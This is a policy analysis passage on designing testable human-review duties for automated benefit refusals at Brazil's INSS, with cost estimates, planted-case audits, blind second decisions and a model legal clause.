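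That assumption is probably wrong, since a claimant who knows she is a 55-year-old woman has more reason to complain than one who applied too early. If 10% of all refused claimants ask for review, but 20% of those with valid claims do, review on request would correct about 3,700 wrongful denials, at 1.9 hours of staff time each. It would use staff time better than automatic review but would leave 27,000 people without a benefit they were entitled to.

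The estimate depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers corrected only 19% of a chatbot's wrong answers. At that rate, reviewing every refusal would still take 70,100 hours but would correct only about 5,800 wrongful denials. Reviewers can also reverse correct refusals, which would number roughly 250,000. Even if reviewers corrected about 18,500 wrongful denials, reversing 5% of the correct refusals would add about 12,500 wrongful grants, and total errors would fall only from 30,700 to 24,700. If they reversed more than 7.4% of correct refusals, review would create more errors than it removed.

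The 70,100 hours equal the work of about 70 full-time officials for half a year, or less than 0.5% of INSS's 18,785 active staff. The actual workload would be larger because the 280,231 refusals exclude assistance and incapacity benefits. In 2022, the disability assistance benefit alone made up just over half of the automatic refusals that CGU counted. The TCU's error rate does not cover that benefit, so there is no good basis for estimating how many of those refusals were wrongful.

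O Popular's *Fila do INSS cai para 1,55 milhão em julho* (2026) reports that INSS refused an average of 668,600 claims a month from January to May 2026, two-thirds more than in 2021. Grants rose slightly faster, so the share of claims refused hardly changed, but requiring human review of refusals would now cover many more people. INSS still had 1.55 million claims waiting in July, so it would be hard to spare staff for the reviews.

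If officials' refusals are wrong at least as often as the software's, it is hard to justify reviewing only the software's. Reviewing all refusals of both kinds at the 2026 pace would take about a million hours in half a year, the work of roughly 1,000 full-time officials, or about 5% of INSS's staff.

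## How to write a review duty that can be tested

A law that requires only "human review" leaves the agency to decide almost everything that makes a review useful. Agencies and firms tend to be satisfied with their own checks. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey of UK organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check its output and 2% reported no oversight. These answers don't show how many mistakes the checks find. The ICO has since called for more evidence for its statutory code, this time on AI agents, with a deadline of 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

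### Which decisions an official reviews

Reviewing every adverse decision protects people who never complain, but it takes the most staff time. Reviewing the automatic refusals INSS issued in half a year would occupy about 70 full-time officials. Review on request, which is the main model in the GDPR, the UK's new rules and the Senate text of Bill 2338, takes much less staff time but misses most people who are wrongly refused.

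A random sample also costs little to review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regulates data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) accepts sampling where an agency makes too many decisions to check each one, but warns that reviewers see the cases only after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample get no protection. Sampling therefore measures errors well but does little to correct them.

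An agency can also pick for review the cases most likely to be wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for US food assistance. After a caseworker's preliminary decision, a language model reads the file and flags possible errors for a human to check. The simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they examine, so it provides no evidence that they would. It also assumes that the model cannot detect income the applicant never disclosed, because the file is unlikely to contain any sign of it.

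INSS could start with refusals in which the claimant's answers conflict with the attachments or the records. If these made up 42% of its automatic refusals, as in the internal auditors' sample, reviewing them would take about 29,400 hours in half a year, compared with 70,100 for all automatic refusals. But *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. A bad selection rule could keep the worst errors from them, so the agency should also review a sample of the cases that the rule leaves out.

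The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can request a review of any other decision that an automated system makes or supports. A benefits law could similarly require human approval before an agency withdraws a pension, and use cheaper forms of review for new claims.

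### Whether the decision waits for the review

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six American systems partly by who bears the loss when they make errors. The recipient does if the agency wrongly suspends benefits, and the state does if the agency pays too much. Lawmakers also choose who bears the loss when they decide whether a benefit can be withdrawn before the review.

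Suppose an agency decides to withdraw 1,000 pensions of 1,600 reais a month, 200 of them wrongly, and a review takes a month. If the agency keeps paying during the review, it pays 1.28 million reais to 800 people who are not entitled to it, and may not get the money back. If it stops paying, 200 people go a month without income they are owed. Continuing to pay is easier to defend when people live on the benefit, because the state can absorb the loss and many pensioners can't.

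Suspending a refusal does not help someone like Josélia de Brito, who was not yet receiving a pension. An agency could make interim payments to new claimants, but this would be expensive because most of those refused are not entitled to the benefit. A quick answer would help her more.

### Time limits and missed deadlines

The Platform Work Directive requires firms to reply to a request for review in writing within two weeks. That is long enough to correct a wrong sex entry in a pension record, but often too short to gather evidence of twenty years of farm work. A law could allow one extension if the reviewer names the missing evidence.

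Tight deadlines also encourage officials to confirm decisions without reading the file. A limit on caseloads reduces that risk but requires more staff. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload for each shift and says people should not do other tasks while overseeing a system.

The law must also set out what happens if nobody carries out the review. If a missed deadline confirms the original decision, the agency benefits from doing nothing. Treating a missed deadline as a grant gives the agency a strong reason to answer, but it also means paying many people who aren't entitled. At the 10.94% error rate that Brazil's audit court found for automatic refusals, 1,000 missed deadlines would produce about 109 correct grants and 891 wrong ones. People who ask for a review were probably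 wrongly refused more often than that, though nobody knows how much more often. A more moderate rule would send overdue cases to a named director and add interest to late payments. If the decision withdrew a benefit, the agency would keep paying it until someone had done the review.

Fines work better against companies than against public agencies. The directive allows fines up to the GDPR's highest limit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. A fine on a benefits agency mostly moves public money from one budget to another, and Brazil's data protection authority cannot fine public bodies.

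### Who reviews, and what they see and write

At a minimum, the reviewer should have had no part in making the decision or writing the rule behind it. For cases with serious consequences, the EDPS checklist adds a second person who judges independently. A second reviewer doubles the staff time, so an agency might reserve this for fraud accusations.

Reviewers also need protection from their own managers. The Platform Work Directive protects people who override automated decisions from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment. A benefits law would also need to protect reviewers' pay, because INSS's productivity bonuses reward staff for finishing cases quickly.

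The reviewer should see the documents, the claimant's account, the rule the software applied and the data it used. Lawmakers could also require reviewers to note their own view before they see the software's result, as the EDPS suggests where time allows. Experiments on such designs have had mixed results, so the requirement is better suited to a trial than to a statute.

Written reasons have stronger support, provided that reviewers must give them whether they confirm or reverse a decision. If only reversals need reasons, agreeing is less work, as it was in Poland's job centres. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports the same concern from a civil-society participant about Avola, a tool that advises benefits caseworkers. Staff who depart from its advice may have to write a report, and quality-control staff then check whether the departure was justified. At five minutes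 per case, writing reasons for half a year of INSS's automatic refusals would take about 23,400 hours.

### Planted cases and blind second decisions

An agency can follow all these rules and still miss most of its errors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to preserve human control but weaken it in practice. It calls for explicit tests of whether reviewers have the power to do their job.

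Airports test baggage screeners with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies in a similar way to test staff who oversee automated decisions, as long as the tests do not harm the staff's performance or affect real people.

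In a benefits office, auditors could run this test with closed claims. Two experts would decide each claim separately, and the auditors would keep only those on which the experts agreed. They would then change the personal details, attach a software refusal to each file and put the files in the reviewers' queue. Some of the refusals must be correct, so that the auditors can also count wrong reversals. The computer system must also keep the results from triggering a letter or a payment.

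If reviewers reverse 60 of 100 planted wrong refusals, they probably reverse between 50% and 70% of all wrong refusals. That range is narrow enough to judge an office. With only 20 planted cases per reviewer, the margin is about 21 points either way, which is too wide to justify disciplining anyone. Testing reviewers on 1,000 wrong and 1,000 correct refusals, at 15 minutes each, would take about 500 hours, less than 1% of the time INSS would need to review all its automatic refusals.

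Reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases, and planting them often can make reviewers more alert than usual. An agency could also improve its score by planting easy cases, so an outside auditor should select the planted cases.

Blind second decisions use real claims instead. A second official decides the same claim without seeing the software's result or the first reviewer's conclusion. If two officials decide the same 1,000 claims and disagree on 120, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 6%. The true rate could be much higher, because both may have made the same mistake on other claims. A panel can then decide the disputed claims and some of those the officials agreed on.

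The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of how much of a decision log to sample, and asks that the sample include both favourable and unfavourable decisions. A fixed percentage doesn't suit every agency. INSS would have to review 28,000 cases to cover 10% of its automatic refusals from half a year, although 1,000 would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. A small agency with 500 refusals would review only 50, which gives a margin of error of about eight points.

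### What the agency publishes

An agency should publish how many people ask for a review, how many decisions the reviewers reverse, and how many of the confirmed decisions courts later overturn. Each figure is easy to misread. Requests may be few because people do not know they can ask, and a reversal rate, like an override rate, does not show whether the changes were right. Few people sue, and judgments can take years, so the court figures will be weak evidence of how well the agency's current reviewers work.

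*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining correction rates with close reading of individual cases. For objections, it also recommends measuring processing times and how often the same error recurs, and testing whether people can use the procedure. A benefits agency could test this by asking people who read poorly to request a review and counting how many manage it without help.

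Governments already publish some information about their systems. The UK's register of public algorithms listed more than 100 by November 2025, and Canada requires federal agencies to publish how effective their automated decision systems are. It would be useful to publish the results of planted tests too, because they directly measure how many wrong decisions reviewers let through.

### Correcting all similar cases

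INSS's badly worded question about maternity leave led to 51,883 automatic refusals in 2022. If a reviewer had reversed one of them, the other women would still have had to complain or apply again. A duty to correct similar cases would have required INSS to look for those cases.

The Platform Work Directive includes part of this duty. If a firm finds that its automated decisions have infringed someone's rights, it must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or ending its use. The directive does not expressly require the firm to look for other people it has already wronged.

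Lawmakers can define similar cases by the cause of the error. If the cause is a rule or a question on a form, the agency should reopen every refusal that was based on it. If the cause is a wrong record, the agency should check whether the same source has produced other wrong records, though an isolated typing error may affect nobody else. In de Brito's case, INSS could compare the sex in its database with other official records for everyone it refused because of age.

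To find these cases, the agency must store the rule, answers and data behind each decision. INSS would struggle to do this now, because its auditors found records missing from most of the files they examined. Reviewers also need someone to report problems to. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the people who check individual cases from those who watch for patterns across groups and those who check legal compliance, and has each group report problems to the others. The EDPS checklist also lets staff halt an entire system if they suspect a general fault. This would protect later claimants from a faulty rule, but their claims would have to wait for an official.

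At 15 minutes each, reopening the 51,883 maternity claims would take about 13,000 hours. Software could do some of the work by finding women whose records already showed they had stopped working. The law should bar the agency from using such a search to cut anyone's benefits, because that would give officials a reason to look for savings rather than correct mistakes.

### Institutional oversight before adoption

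Under Green's proposal for "institutional oversight", an agency that wants to use an algorithm must first write a report with evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body must then approve the report.

Some uses would fail immediately because they violate basic rights, however accurate the software is. For the rest, Green considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on transparency and on rigorous tests for the specific task, and the standard is higher when mistakes would do more harm.

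| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Checking whether someone has reached pension age needs almost no discretion, so INSS would probably place this check in the top left cell. But if the database often records the wrong sex, the check belongs in the bottom left cell, and INSS would have to show that the software helps.

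Green wants experiments before an agency adopts software that its officials will work with. Developers would test the arrangement first on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who would use it. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring when officials override the software, because behaviour can change. None of the 41 policies Green surveyed required pre-deployment tests of how people and the algorithm work together.

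For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. US federal agencies could adapt their procedure for regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them. The EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment.

Canada has some of this in force. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires an impact assessment before launch and, for all but the lowest-impact systems, a published review by outside experts. The department head must approve systems at the third of the four impact levels, and the Treasury Board must approve those at the fourth. The directive requires training for staff but no test of whether they can catch errors.

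One objection to Green's proposal is the burden. INSS had 536 active scenarios for six types of benefit. If each needed experiments and a public vote, claimants would lose many quick grants, and more claims would go to officials, whose refusals were wrong at least as often as the software's. Green limits his proposal to high-stakes decisions, and lawmakers could narrow it further by requiring approval only for new grounds of refusal, with a shorter test for changes.

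The evidence may also be too weak if it comes from experiments on members of the public rather than benefits officials, and people who know they are in an experiment may try harder. Green puts the burden of proof on the agency, so weak evidence would count against adoption. Yet nobody requires an agency to prove that unaided officials decide well. A fairer test would compare decisions on the same claims by officials working alone, by the software, and by officials reviewing the software's decisions.

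Capture is harder to prevent. The agency writes its own report, and Canada's directive lets a contracted vendor act as the outside expert. Companies and organised groups are more likely to comment on a proposal than people who cannot read it, and Green admits that how to secure real public participation remains unsolved. The EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux that starts from distrust of the overseers. It would limit their terms, have several people or bodies share decisions, and let courts hear challenges. Having an outside auditor keep the test cases secret would also make it harder for an agency to manipulate the results.

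### A model clause for a benefits agency

1. This clause applies whenever the agency refuses, reduces or withdraws a benefit, or grants less than the claimant's records might support, whether an official or software made the decision.
2. The agency tells the person the reason, the facts it relied on, and how to ask for a review online, by telephone or in person. It completes the review within 14 days, or 45 if the reviewer names missing evidence.
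3. Without waiting for a request, an official reviews every reduction or withdrawal before it takes effect, every refusal in which the answers, documents or records conflict, and a random sample of other decisions.
4. The reviewer took no part in the decision or in writing its rule, sees the whole file and the grounds, and can correct the record and replace the decision. Whatever the result, the reviewer writes down which evidence settles each disputed condition. The agency limits caseloads and does not reward reviewers for speed or agreement.
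5. If the agency misses the deadline, existing payments continue and a named director decides the case within five working days. Late payments earn interest.
6. If an error may have affected other people, the agency stops using the faulty rule or data, finds the decisions of the past five years with the same cause, and corrects them without a request. It may not use this search to reduce anyone's benefit.
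7. Every year, an outside auditor tests the reviewers with planted cases and blind second decisions. The auditor publishes the results with the rates of request, reversal and later reversal in court.
8. The agency may not let software refuse claims on a new ground until the auditor has published a test of the software and its reviewers, and they have reached a pass mark set by the legislature.

| Paragraph | What rests on evidence | What rests on judgment |
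|---|---|---|
| 1 | INSS officials' refusals were wrong at least as often as the software's | Treating low grants as adverse decisions |
| 2 | Few refused claimants appeal, so the agency must make it easy to ask | The 14 and 45 days |
| 3 | Conflicting answers were common in INSS's automatic refusals | Stronger protection for people who already receive a benefit |
| 4 | Students who had to give reasons accepted less bad advice, and time pressure discouraged careful work in Poland and at INSS | The degree of independence and the size of the caseload |
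| 5 | Nothing direct | All of it |
| 6 | Single rules at INSS caused tens of thousands of refusals | The five years and the ban on reductions |
| 7 | Statistics and airport practice, but no trials in benefits offices | The choice of an outside auditor |
| 8 | In experiments, reviewers sometimes added more errors than they removed | The pass mark |

To set the pass mark, legislators would have to decide how many wrongful grants they would accept to prevent one wrongful denial.
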